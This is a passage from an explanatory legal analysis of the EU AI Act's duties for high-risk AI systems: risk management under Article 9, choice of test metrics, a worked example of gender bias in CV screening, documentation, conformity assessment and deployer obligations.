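Article 9(3) limits all of these duties to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. The 2021 proposal had no such limit. According to Schuett, the French presidency of the Council first proposed the limit in 2022, and the Czech presidency kept it.

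Suppose the CV program scores women lower because it marks down career breaks. The provider can change that through design, so Article 9 covers the risk. If the employer in Lyon instead sets the program to require ten years of unbroken employment, the provider may be unable to prevent this, but it can warn employers about the effect, so Article 9 probably still covers the risk. If a recruiter rejects all the women on a fair shortlist out of prejudice, the provider can do little about it, and the risk falls outside Article 9.

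A provider can usually give a warning with little effort, so the limit excludes less than it first seems to. It mainly excludes decisions that only the deployer can make: whether to use AI for this job, which staff read the results, how much weight they give them, and what happens to the people the program ranks low. Deployers have their own duties in these matters, though only some of them must assess the impact on fundamental rights in advance.

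Some risks are hard to assign to either the provider or the deployer. If 40 employers use the same program and it misjudges an applicant, that person may receive 40 rejections, while each employer knows only about its own. The provider could in principle study the combined effect, but it is debatable whether the provider can "reasonably" reduce that effect.

Read literally, Article 9(3) would also require a provider to weigh a moderate risk that it can reduce, but not a grave risk that nobody can reasonably reduce. The grave risk might then also be left out of the judgment on whether the system is acceptable, and Schuett's conclusion that a provider must stop would fail in the cases where it matters most. The more sensible reading is that the article excludes few grave risks, because a provider can nearly always inform deployers about them. Under either reading, a provider can't know whether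 a risk is reducible before examining it, so it would do well to list the risks first and exclude some later, with reasons.

### Design first, information last

Article 9(5) puts the provider's measures in order:

1. Eliminate or reduce the risks through design and development, as far as this is technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, mitigate and control the risks that design cannot eliminate.
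3. Give deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training.

Schuett traces this order to an international guide for writers of safety standards, which puts safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. If a language model produces abusive text, the provider could first train it further to produce less, then add a filter to catch what still gets through, and finally tell customers about the remaining problem. The provider must not skip a feasible design change just because a warning is cheaper. The order makes sense because a design change protects people whichever customer uses the system, whereas a warning helps only if someone reads it and acts on it.

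The provider must also consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and the setting where the deployer will probably use the system. If the system is a hiring program, for example, an error rate broken down by group may be enough for a bank with its own statisticians, but a small restaurant owner who uses it to hire waiters needs plainer advice.

A measure that reduces one risk can create another. To find out whether disabled applicants fare worse, for instance, a company may need data on who is disabled, which puts their privacy at risk. Article 9(4) requires providers to consider such interactions and strike "an appropriate balance", but does not define it.

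How far a provider can reduce risk through design depends on how it built the system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides AI-assisted recruitment into five stages. The software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, scores each applicant's fit with the job, and draws up a shortlist. A recruiter then makes the final decision. A provider that trained its own scoring model can inspect the features the model uses and remove one, but a provider that sends the CVs to another firm's large language model may be unable to do this, because that firm may keep the model's details secret.

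Punzi and colleagues developed their analysis with software and compliance staff at a bank. They conclude that such information gaps can keep the recruitment system's provider from gathering the evidence it needs, even though it remains responsible for the finished system. That leaves the provider with cruder design options, such as deleting names and dates from CVs before the model processes them, or choosing a different model.

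### Testing, and the choice of what to measure

Providers must test a high-risk system at suitable points during development, and always before they market it or put it into service. They test to find the right measures for reducing risk, and to establish that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements. Consistent performance is difficult to achieve because AI systems often perform worse in settings that differ from their training data. For example, a hiring program trained on applications to software firms may misjudge nurses. Providers may also test in real-world conditions under separate rules. Schuett sees no obstacle to hiring an outside firm for the tests as long as the provider remains responsible.

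The provider must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. The 2021 proposal said "preliminarily defined", which Schuett took as a sign that metrics might have to change as knowledge improved. The final wording makes clear that the provider must set the metrics and thresholds before testing, so that it cannot choose them to fit the results.

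Measurement doesn't suit every requirement. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) distinguishes tests, which examine how a system behaves, from controls, which establish that safeguards and procedures are in place. For example, a test checks how the system copes when the incoming data change, and a control checks that a person can take over from the system at any time.

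Even where a provider can measure, it has to decide what to measure. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app that supposedly detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. If 200 people in 100,000 have melanoma, a program that labels everyone healthy is 99.8% accurate but misses all 200 patients.

The researchers identify four choices behind any such figure: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on, and what result to accept. All four involve judgments about whose errors matter. For example, plain accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm equally, although the missed melanoma may be fatal and the false alarm may only lead to an unnecessary appointment.

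The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. In its request to the standards bodies, the Commission explained that accuracy here means a system's ability to perform its task, not the statistical measure of that name. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it unclear whether anyone was developing them. Providers must at least record which metrics they chose and why these are appropriate.

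### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The Californian company tests its CV-screening program on 10,000 past applications, half from men and half from women, with similar qualifications overall. The program scores each application and shortlists those above a fixed mark. The Act sets no threshold for comparing shortlisting rates, so the company decided before the test that the rate for women must be at least 0.85 times the rate for men.

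| Version | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Ratio of rates | Against the floor of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 1,000 of 5,000 (20%) | 650 of 5,000 (13%) | 13 ÷ 20 = 0.65 | Fails |
| After the design change | 940 of 5,000 (18.8%) | 830 of 5,000 (16.6%) | 16.6 ÷ 18.8 = 0.88 | Passes |

The original program fails the test, so the company investigates and finds that the program favors applicants with unbroken employment. More women than men in the sample had taken career breaks, so this feature acts as a proxy for sex even though the program never receives an applicant's sex. Under Article 9(5), changing the design comes before warning recruiters about the problem. Removing the feature is technically feasible, so the company removes it and retrains the program. When the company repeats the test, the ratio rises to 0.88.

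The residual risk is still considerable. If the program shortlisted women at the same rate as men, 940 women would be on the shortlist instead of 830. The shortfall is 110 women in 5,000, down from 350 before the change, and each of those 110 may lose the chance of an interview.

The true ratio could still be below the floor of 0.85. If the test applications are a random sample of those the program will process in use, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.81 to 0.96. A more cautious company could have decided in advance that the whole interval must lie above the floor. At the same shortlisting rates, it would then have needed about 25,000 applications from each group to pass.

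A different metric could change the result. Suppose experienced recruiters, without seeing the scores, judge 900 of the men and 900 of the women to be qualified. The revised program shortlists 720 of these men and 585 of these women, or 80% and 65%. The ratio is 0.81, so the program would fall below the same floor for qualified applicants, even though it passed on overall shortlisting rates. Article 9 does not specify which metric the company should have used. A company that already knows roughly how its program behaves can choose the metric that makes the program look better and still comply with the letter of the rule that metrics be set before testing.

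Suppose the company keeps its original metric and judges the risk acceptable, provided it adds a control. Instead of rejecting applications just below the mark, the program will send them to a recruiter to read. The company then tells the employer in Lyon about the 0.88 ratio, the kinds of jobs and applicants it is based on, and the remaining disadvantage for women. It advises the employer not to reject anyone on the score alone and to compare shortlisting rates in its own recruitment. It also offers the recruiters training.

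The employer now must arrange for someone to read borderline applications and must decide how far to rely on the ranking. If the company tested the program on applications for office jobs and the employer is hiring warehouse staff, the figure of 0.88 is a poor guide.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

The company in the example decided for itself that 0.88 was good enough. Under Article 9(5), the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who judges or by what standard. The provider has to judge first because the duty falls on it, but an authority or a court may later disagree.

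Schuett borrows a definition from the same international guide, which defines an acceptable risk as one that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Given the Act's purpose, Schuett reads those values as requiring a high level of protection. But Schuett admits that nobody has settled how much fairness is enough, or how much privacy to give up for more fairness. Until standards offer more guidance, providers will have to use their own definitions or adopt popular ones.

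Schuett adds that providers may want to consider their risk appetite, meaning how much risk they are willing to take. A company can reasonably decide how much of its own money to risk, but risk appetite is a doubtful guide in recruitment, where applicants bear most of the harm.

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, by the legal scholars Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), examines when a provider may stop reducing risk. The 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. The scholars call this unworkable if read strictly, because a provider can always add one more measure.

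They point to medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to a risk management standard that let manufacturers consider cost, and the revised European version excluded economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about where manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost analyses in a separate document, and those that followed this advice still weighed costs but did not show certifiers the analysis.

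Fraser and Bello y Villarino would rather have providers weigh the trade-offs openly, using a reasonableness test like the one in negligence law. In negligence cases, courts consider how likely and how severe the harm is, what a precaution costs, and how much less useful it makes the activity. A speed limit of 5 km per hour, for example, would prevent accidents but make driving much less useful. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would give risk more weight than cost. They recommend a standard known as "as low as reasonably practicable", which excuses a company only from measures whose burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

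The choice of standard can decide whether the company in the example has to do more. Suppose another round of work on the program would cost €200,000 and put 60 more women on shortlists over the program's life. If someone values each place at €2,000, the benefit is €120,000.

| Standard | When the provider may stop | Is the €200,000 measure required? |
|---|---|---|
| As far as possible, read strictly | When no further reduction is possible | Yes, whatever it costs |
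| As low as reasonably practicable | When the next measure is grossly disproportionate to the risk | Yes, in all likelihood |
| Plain cost-benefit test | When the next measure costs more than the harm it prevents | No |

If the work cost €20 million, the company could refuse it under the second standard, but not under the first.

The calculation depends on the €2,000, and the Act sets no price for a lost interview. Fraser and Bello y Villarino take this objection seriously. Even judges find it hard to weigh people's interests against each other, and they have the authority to do it. Engineers at a software company lack that authority, and their employer gains if they resolve doubts in favour of lower costs. The two scholars grant that the phrase "as far as possible" at least signals to such companies that the regulator will not tolerate recklessness.

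The scholars reply that a strict rule only hides the choice of how much risk to accept. Providers have to stop reducing risk somewhere, and in practice they stop at the "state of the art", roughly what the industry regards as good practice. Standards bodies and large technology companies then decide how much risk the public bears. The scholars cite Google, which announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepts, in order to keep up with OpenAI. They want regulators to issue guidance on acceptable risk and give affected groups a say.

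The reply is convincing on the main point, since somebody has to make the value judgment under any standard. The remedy is less certain to work, because Fraser and Bello y Villarino themselves report that civil society groups lack the money and status to take a real part in standard-setting, and often aren't eligible to.

The final text is a compromise. The legislators replaced "as far as possible" with Parliament's "as far as technically feasible". They did not adopt Parliament's requirement that risks be "reasonably judged" acceptable, and they moved the involvement of experts and outside stakeholders from the article to recital 65, which isn't binding.

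"Technically feasible" does not mention cost, so a strict authority could demand any design change that engineers can make. But other parts of Article 9 call for "appropriate and targeted" measures, an "appropriate balance", and attention only to risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce. *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act* (2025) likewise proposes matching the strictness of measures to the severity and uncertainty of the risks. A provider can probably refuse a measure with a tiny benefit and an enormous cost, but it would have a weak case for refusing an effective measure merely because its profits would suffer.

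### Trading rights against benefits

It is harder to say whether a system's benefits can make a risk to fundamental rights acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think that benefits should count. Some of the riskiest systems may also be the most useful, such as software that makes hiring or lending less biased, and a rule that ignored their benefits could keep them off the market. Weighing benefits can also count against a system, since even a well-managed risk may be too high if the system is of little use to anyone.

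Article 9 does not mention benefits, unlike the law on medical devices, which expressly lets manufacturers weigh risks against benefits. The legislators also left out a proposal by Parliament to have providers weigh measures against a system's potential benefits. This suggests that a provider can't simply offset harm to some people with gains for others. Supporters of weighing can reply that "acceptable" is a broad term and that the Act also aims to support innovation.

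Whether a risk is acceptable may depend largely on whether the people who bear it also benefit. A patient exposed to mistakes by triage software may also get faster treatment, but the 110 women missing from the shortlist gain nothing from the hours that the employer saves. The provider's judgment also does not bind the courts, so a woman who has lost an interview can still sue the employer for discrimination, even if the provider judged the risk acceptable in good faith.

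Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, criticize the EU for equating trustworthy AI with AI whose risks are acceptable. After reviewing research on institutional trust and AI in the public sector, they conclude that this view rests on a simplistic idea of trust and that the EU is overselling what its law can achieve. In an earlier version, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022) warned that people's trust in AI may not match how trustworthy it is. Applicants might trust a program too much because it bears the CE marking, or distrust a sound one because they had no say in its use.

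Article 9 is defensible as a duty on providers, because it needs to be something authorities can enforce. An inspector can examine how a company reached its floor of 0.85, but can't order the public to trust the result. This defence doesn't justify advertising the outcome as trust. Fraser and Bello y Villarino come close to the same criticism when they write that judgments on acceptable risk will promote trustworthiness only if the people who make them have legitimacy.

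### The draft standard on risk management

CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard for Article 9, prEN 18228, which the European Parliament listed among the standards still in development in October 2026. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), turns Article 9 into a sequence of steps familiar from product safety. The steps run from identifying hazards, through testing and risk control, to reviewing the overall residual risk.

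The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but does not specify acceptable levels. An annex covers criteria for interferences with fundamental rights, but it is informative, meaning it offers guidance and adds no requirements. Two companies could therefore follow the same procedure and set floors of 0.85 and 0.75. Each would need evidence for its choice, and an authority might still reject either. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues similarly expect the separate standard on accuracy to help with procedure but leave the hard choices to providers.

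Many companies already use ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, or ISO/IEC 23894, its counterpart for AI, which Irigoyen and colleagues describe as aligned with ISO 31000. Neither can replace the European standard, because both use a different concept of risk. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and risk management as how an organisation directs and controls itself with regard to risk. The draft European standard follows the Act's definition and covers harm to people. It expressly excludes the management of risks that organisations face.

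In the CV example, a company following ISO 31000 might rate the disadvantage to women as a minor risk if few are likely to notice it or sue. Under the European draft, only the harm to the women counts. A company can reuse techniques from the ISO standards, such as methods for identifying and ranking risks, but it has to apply them to other people's losses instead of its own.

CEN and CENELEC submitted the draft for comment on 7 May 2026. In Germany the comment period ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from DIN, the national standards body. CEN-CENELEC plan to publish the standard on 30 March 2027, about eight months before the duties for listed uses begin. Providers get the presumption of compliance only after the Official Journal cites the published standard.

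To save time, CEN and CENELEC have decided they can skip the usual formal vote on AI standards if the comment stage ends with approval. In that case they will leave the comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If they do this with prEN 18228, critics who want firmer rules on acceptable risk will have to wait for the second edition, and the first providers will set their thresholds without those rules.

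## What must be documented, and who checks it?

A provider that judges its system's remaining risks acceptable may have to defend that judgment to an inspector years later. The AI Act therefore requires providers of high-risk systems to keep records of what they found, what they did about it and what they told their customers. In practice, these duties do not apply before 2 December 2027.

The table summarises the amended rules. The full text is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess high-risk systems.

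| Record | Author | Main readers | Retention period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Provider | Authorities, and a notified body if one takes part | 10 years |
| Quality management documents | Provider | The same | 10 years |
| Instructions for use | Provider | Deployers, and the public through the EU database | 10 years, as part of the technical documentation |
| Logs | The system, automatically | Provider and deployer; authorities on request | At least 6 months |
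| Declaration of conformity | Provider | Authorities, importers, distributors, and the public through the EU database | 10 years |
| Certificates and decisions | Notified body | Provider and authorities | 10 years |
| EU database entry | Provider | The public, with exceptions for policing and migration | No fixed period; the provider must keep it up to date |

In the current text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18*, the ten years run from the day the system goes on the market or into service, however long customers use it. If a company starts selling a program in January 2028 and an employer still sorts CVs with it in 2039, the company may already have thrown the file away. The article doesn't specify whether each new version starts a new period, so a cautious provider would count from the latest one. If a provider goes bankrupt, national rules determine how the authorities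 can still access the file.

### The technical documentation

An authority should be able to work out from the technical documentation whether a system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must write it before marketing the system and then keep it current. Annex IV lists nine items:

1. A general description, including the intended purpose and the instructions for use.
2. How the provider built the system: the design choices and the assumptions behind them, any trade-offs between requirements, the origin of the training data, the human oversight the system needs, and the tests. Each test report must carry a date and the signature of the person responsible.
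3. How the system performs, including its accuracy for specific groups of people, and the foreseeable sources of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights.
4. Why the chosen performance metrics suit this system.
5. A detailed description of the risk management system.
6. Relevant changes over the system's life.
7. The harmonised standards the provider applied, or the solutions it used instead.
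8. A copy of the declaration of conformity.
9. The plan for monitoring the system after release.

The second and fourth items partly address a weakness in the testing rules, which let the provider choose the metric. The CV-sorting program passed its maker's test of overall shortlisting rates but would have failed a test of the rates for qualified applicants alone. Annex IV requires all test reports, so a company that has run the second test must include the result. It can avoid disclosing a bad result by never running that test, but it must then explain in writing why the first metric was appropriate, and an inspector can challenge the explanation.

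A provider that builds on another firm's language model cannot complete the second item alone. Article 25(4) requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully. This agreement should narrow the information gap that Punzi and colleagues found in recruitment software, although a small provider may have little bargaining power against a large model developer.

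### Instructions and logs

Deployers depend on the instructions for use, because the Act gives them no right to see the technical documentation. The instructions must be concise, complete, correct and clear. They must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, the circumstances that could make the system less accurate, and any foreseeable use or misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also describe the human oversight measures, the maintenance the system needs and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.

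The instructions must include results for particular groups only "when appropriate", whereas Annex IV has no such qualifier. A provider that gives an embarrassing figure only to the authorities takes a risk, because the instructions must cover foreseeable risks to fundamental rights in any case. If a program shortlists fewer women, it is hard to describe those risks honestly without saying so.

Logs record what the system did in use. They must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, help monitor the system after release, and help the deployer follow its operation. The Act sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as one that searches for a face in a crowd. These logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

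The provider of a CV-screening program has to work out which information is relevant to log. A useful log would contain the program's version, each applicant's score, the settings the employer chose, and whether a recruiter opened the application. An investigator could then tell whether women were screened out because of the model or because the employer had required ten years of unbroken employment.

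Providers must keep only the logs they control. If the program runs on the employer's own servers, the employer must keep them. Whoever holds the logs must keep them for at least six months and for a period that suits the system's purpose, but data protection law can limit how long a company may hold applicants' data. An applicant who first suspects discrimination after a year may therefore find that the record of her score is gone, even though the technical documentation still exists.

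### One finding, from the risk file to the recruiter

Under the Act, the finding that the CV program put women at a disadvantage would pass through four places:

1. **Risk file.** The company records the hazard and its estimate of the risk. It also records its design change, the added human check on borderline applications, and the risk that remains.
2. **Test report.** The engineer responsible signs a report with the results before and after the design change, the floor the company had set and the statistical uncertainty.
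3. **Instructions for use.** The company warns employers of the remaining disadvantage for women, states the limits of its test and tells them to have someone read the borderline applications.
4. **Oversight plan.** The employer in Lyon gives two trained recruiters the time to read those applications and the authority to overrule the program. It also compares shortlisting rates every quarter.

Deployers must follow the instructions and assign oversight to competent people, though the Act does not require a document called an oversight plan. The employer can plan only for risks it knows about, so without the warning in the instructions, it would have no particular reason to pay recruiters to read applications the program ranked just below the cutoff.

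An inspector can follow the same steps in reverse. Suppose the logs show that nobody opened the borderline applications. If the instructions included a step to open them, the employer has probably failed in its duties. If they didn't, the inspector can check whether the provider's risk file mentioned this measure and, if so, ask why the provider didn't tell its customers about it.

### Quality management and its new standard

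In addition to technical documentation for each system, Article 17 requires a quality management system that covers how the company works. This must include written policies and procedures for design, testing, data management, risk management, changes to the system, incident reporting and contact with authorities, and an accountability framework that sets out who is responsible for each of these. Banks and other financial institutions can largely rely on the governance rules they already follow, but they still need the Act's procedures for risk management, post-market monitoring and serious incidents.

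A European standard, EN 18286, now covers this duty. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and announced its publication on 30 July. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard contains requirements and guidance for setting up, running and maintaining a quality management system, and providers in any sector can use it.

The Commission has also cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal, which is the step needed for a presumption of compliance. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission cites a standard only after reviewing it and finding it satisfactory. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, says EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, following Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

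The Act leaves a small doubt about whether the standard gives a presumption of compliance with the quality management requirements in Article 17. Article 40(1) grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems, such as risk management and accuracy, but Article 17 is in Section 3. Smith wrote in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft, that the standard would "hopefully" confer a presumption for Article 17. The 2026 amendment strengthens that reading because it added a sentence to Article 40(2) that refers to a presumption for both sections. The Commission also probably would not have cited the standard if it had no legal effect on quality management.

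Many companies already hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, but these certificates do not give them a presumption of conformity with the Act. According to Smith, the AI Office signalled in May 2024 that this standard did not match the Act in every respect, and it did not become part of the European set of standards.

ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). This is one exception to Fraser and Bello y Villarino's complaint that civil society rarely gets a real say.

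A company can meet EN 18286 and still sell a biased program, because the standard covers the company's procedures, not the program's results. For risk management, data quality and accuracy, providers must describe their own solutions until the Commission cites the remaining standards. If those standards are late or do not adequately address fundamental rights, the Commission can, under certain conditions, adopt "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity.

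### Relief for smaller firms

The 2026 amendment lightened the paperwork in three ways, though each has limits.

Small and medium-sized enterprises may supply simplified versions of the Annex IV items, and the amendment extended this option to small mid-caps. Companies that choose this option must use the Commission's form, which notified bodies must accept. The amended article sets no deadline for the Commission to produce the form.

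Quality management must be proportionate to the provider's size, and the amendment adds an explicit reference to small mid-caps here too. Small and medium-sized enterprises can now follow simplified rules for some parts of quality management, an option previously reserved for microenterprises. Only firms without partner or linked enterprises qualify, so a start-up that belongs to a large group doesn't. The Commission must write guidelines on which parts a firm can simplify.

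The third change shortens the registration entry for systems exempted under Article 6(3). In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the legislators call registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, and justify the shorter entry as more proportionate.

None of this lowers the requirements for the system itself. Article 17 still requires providers of any size to maintain the rigour and level of protection needed for compliance. This matters because a company with 40 employees can sell a program that screens a million applicants.

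### Who assesses a system before it is sold

Before marketing a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment. The rules on this formally apply already, because the amendment delayed Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter and conformity assessment is in Section 5. In practice, they cover no systems until the classification rules in Section 1 take effect, because those rules determine which systems are high-risk.

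For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including recruitment, credit and education, the provider assesses its own system. Under this procedure, called internal control and set out in Annex VI, the provider first verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it verifies that its development process and its monitoring after release match the documentation. Annex VI does not require different people to write and examine the documentation. The provider cannot choose the Act's notified-body procedure instead, although it can hire a private auditor.

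Providers of biometric systems, the eighth area, may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise a notified body must take part. The only standard cited so far covers quality management, so if nothing else is ready by December 2027, providers of facial recognition and emotion recognition systems will need a notified body. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

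A notified body can investigate the system as well as check that the file is complete. Under Annex VII, it can obtain access to the training and test data, demand further tests and, if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory, run its own. It can examine the trained model if all other reasonable means have failed. If the training data fall short of the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After approval, the notified body carries out periodic audits. Its certificates last up to four years for listed uses and five for products, and it can renew them after a reassessment.

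Providers of AI in products such as medical devices follow the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, which must also cover the Act's requirements. Since the amendment, this also applies when the product's AI has a use listed in Annex III. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside check if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI.

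The bodies that assess these products may, under certain conditions, assess the AI in them before gaining approval under the AI Act. The amended article requires them to apply for that approval by 28 January 2028. The preamble instead describes a power that lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, the power would expire about six months before the product duties begin, and manufacturers could face a shortage of assessors when they need them.

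In the few cases where the AI Office supervises a system that needs an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for that assessment but must delegate the work to notified bodies at the provider's expense.

### Declaration, CE marking and registration

Once the assessment is complete, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. It states that the system meets the Act's requirements and, if the system processes personal data, complies with data protection law. The provider issues the declaration under its sole responsibility, so the provider remains answerable even if a notified body has approved the system.

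The provider then affixes the CE marking, in digital form for software supplied online. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. A CE marking without a number on recruitment software therefore means that the provider assessed the software itself.

Providers of listed systems must also register them in the EU database, with a copy of the declaration and the electronic instructions for use. A rejected applicant who knows the program's name could look it up and read the warning about women. Entries for police and border systems are in a restricted section and do not include the instructions, so the people affected by these systems have access to less information about them. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers, and systems that are high-risk only by the product route do not need an entry.

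A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications.

Other companies in the supply chain check that the paperwork exists. The Californian company must appoint a representative in the EU before selling the CV program there. The representative verifies that the declaration and technical documentation exist and that the right assessment took place. The importer in Rotterdam checks the same things, along with the CE marking and the instructions. A distributor checks for the marking, the declaration and the instructions. None of them has to repeat the tests, but an importer or distributor with reason to think the system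 breaks the rules must not sell it.

### What an assessor can test

Whoever carries out the assessment, some requirements are easier to verify than others. Buscemi and colleagues broke the Act's demands down into eleven groups of requirements and assigned tests of behaviour, controls on procedures, or both to each. Two of the groups differ sharply:

| Requirement | Tests | Controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
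| Robustness and safety | 5 | 2 | Stress tests, simulated attacks, and whether a model's stated confidence matches its results |
| Human oversight | 0 | 7 | Whether a person can take over, and whether logs are tamper-evident |

An assessor can attack a system and measure how often it fails. For human oversight, the assessor confirms that an override exists and that the company has specified who supervises the system. These checks provide little evidence of whether a tired recruiter would ever disagree with the system's ranking of candidates.

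The classification is the researchers' proposal, based on standards, audit manuals and the scientific literature. They did not run an experiment to find out what is measurable. A provider could test some oversight by planting twenty plainly wrong rankings among real ones and counting how many the recruiters catch. The mapping is also broader than the law in places, since three of the seven oversight checks concern users' consent and preferences, which Article 14 does not mention. Still, if assessors stick to checks like these, a company with good documents and poor supervision could pass an assessment of human oversight.

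### Should providers mark their own work?

For most listed uses, the same company chooses the metric, runs the test, decides whether the result is acceptable, writes and checks the file, and signs the declaration. It earns nothing from the system until it goes on sale. The people who bear the risk, such as job applicants, can read at most the database entry. One objection is that the company will tend to judge in its own favour. It may do so without lying, by never running a test that would reveal a problem.

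Defenders of the arrangement can point out that the signed declaration makes the provider responsible for compliance. An authority can later demand the whole file and the logs under the provider's control, and it can fine the provider for breaching its duties or giving misleading answers. The provider must also keep the file for ten years, so the file could serve as evidence if the provider cut corners.

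How much this deters depends on how likely an inspection is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider can save €200,000 by skipping a thorough bias test. If it considers only the money, skipping the test stops paying once the chance of a maximum fine exceeds:

saving ÷ maximum fine

For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover (€3 million), so the threshold is 1 in 15. For a small company with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum is €600,000 and the threshold is 1 in 3. Few authorities are likely to catch one offender in three. The company also risks losing sales and damaging its reputation, but the lower maximum for small firms clearly weakens the deterrent.

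Liability helps less in recruitment than in product safety. A patient injured by a faulty device can claim compensation under EU product liability law, but an applicant can't use that law to claim for a lost interview. The applicant would have to rely on discrimination law, usually against the employer, and would first have to suspect that something had gone wrong. When few applicants complain, inspectors also have few leads to follow.

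Outside assessment also has problems. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, and there may not be enough qualified assessors. Recital 125 of the Act gives assessors' limited experience with risks outside product safety as a reason to restrict their role at first. In the CV example, a notified body with access to the data could have run the test on qualified applicants and found the ratio of 0.81, but it would have had no legal threshold to compare it with. Outside assessors would therefore be most useful for finding missing tests and metrics chosen because they favour the provider, and much less useful for deciding how much disadvantage is acceptable.

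The Commission can require assessment by notified bodies in the other seven areas without a new law. Under Article 43(6), it must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity to do the assessments. Much of the evidence on how well internal control works will have to come from inspections, so if national authorities rarely check the files, the Commission will have little basis for deciding either way.

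## What must organisations that use a high-risk system do?

However thoroughly a provider tests and documents a system, its customers decide who reads the results and what happens to the people the system scores. The AI Act therefore gives deployers their own duties. Article 26 sets routine duties for every deployer of a high-risk system, Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights, and Article 25 treats certain deployers as providers. All three apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III. Articles 25 and 26 also apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, but Article 27 covers only the listed uses.

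Some deployers may have longer to comply. Under recital 39 of the 2026 amendment, the exemption for systems already on the market also covers copies sold later. A bank could apparently install a credit-scoring system in 2029 and have none of these duties if the first copy went on sale in 2026 and the design has not changed significantly since.

### The routine duties

The 2026 amendment left Article 26 unchanged. Under the official text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a deployer of a high-risk system must:

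- take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them
- monitor the system, inform the provider where relevant, and suspend use or report an incident when something goes seriously wrong
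- keep the logs it controls for at least six months
- cooperate with the authorities

In the firm in Lyon that screens job applicants, the recruiters who supervise the program need the power to overrule it. A trainee who has to ask the head of personnel before reversing a rejection would not meet this requirement. The Act does not specify how many supervisors a deployer needs or how long they must spend on each case. The firm may organise its staff as it likes to carry out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated.

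The duty on input data covers only the data the firm controls. If the firm lets applicants send photographs of their CVs and the program misreads half of them, the firm has to fix the problem, because it controls that input. It is not responsible for the data on which the Californian company trained the program.

Deployers must also tell certain people about their use of high-risk systems. An employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people. Job applicants are not yet workers, so they depend on the second rule, which has no deadline. A notice in the job advertisement would give applicants time to ask questions. A line in the rejection letter would be of little use to them, but an employer might argue that it is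 enough.

Some deployers have special rules. Public authorities must register their use of a listed system and may not use one that is missing from the EU database. Banks and insurers meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of financial services law, and they keep the logs with their other financial records.

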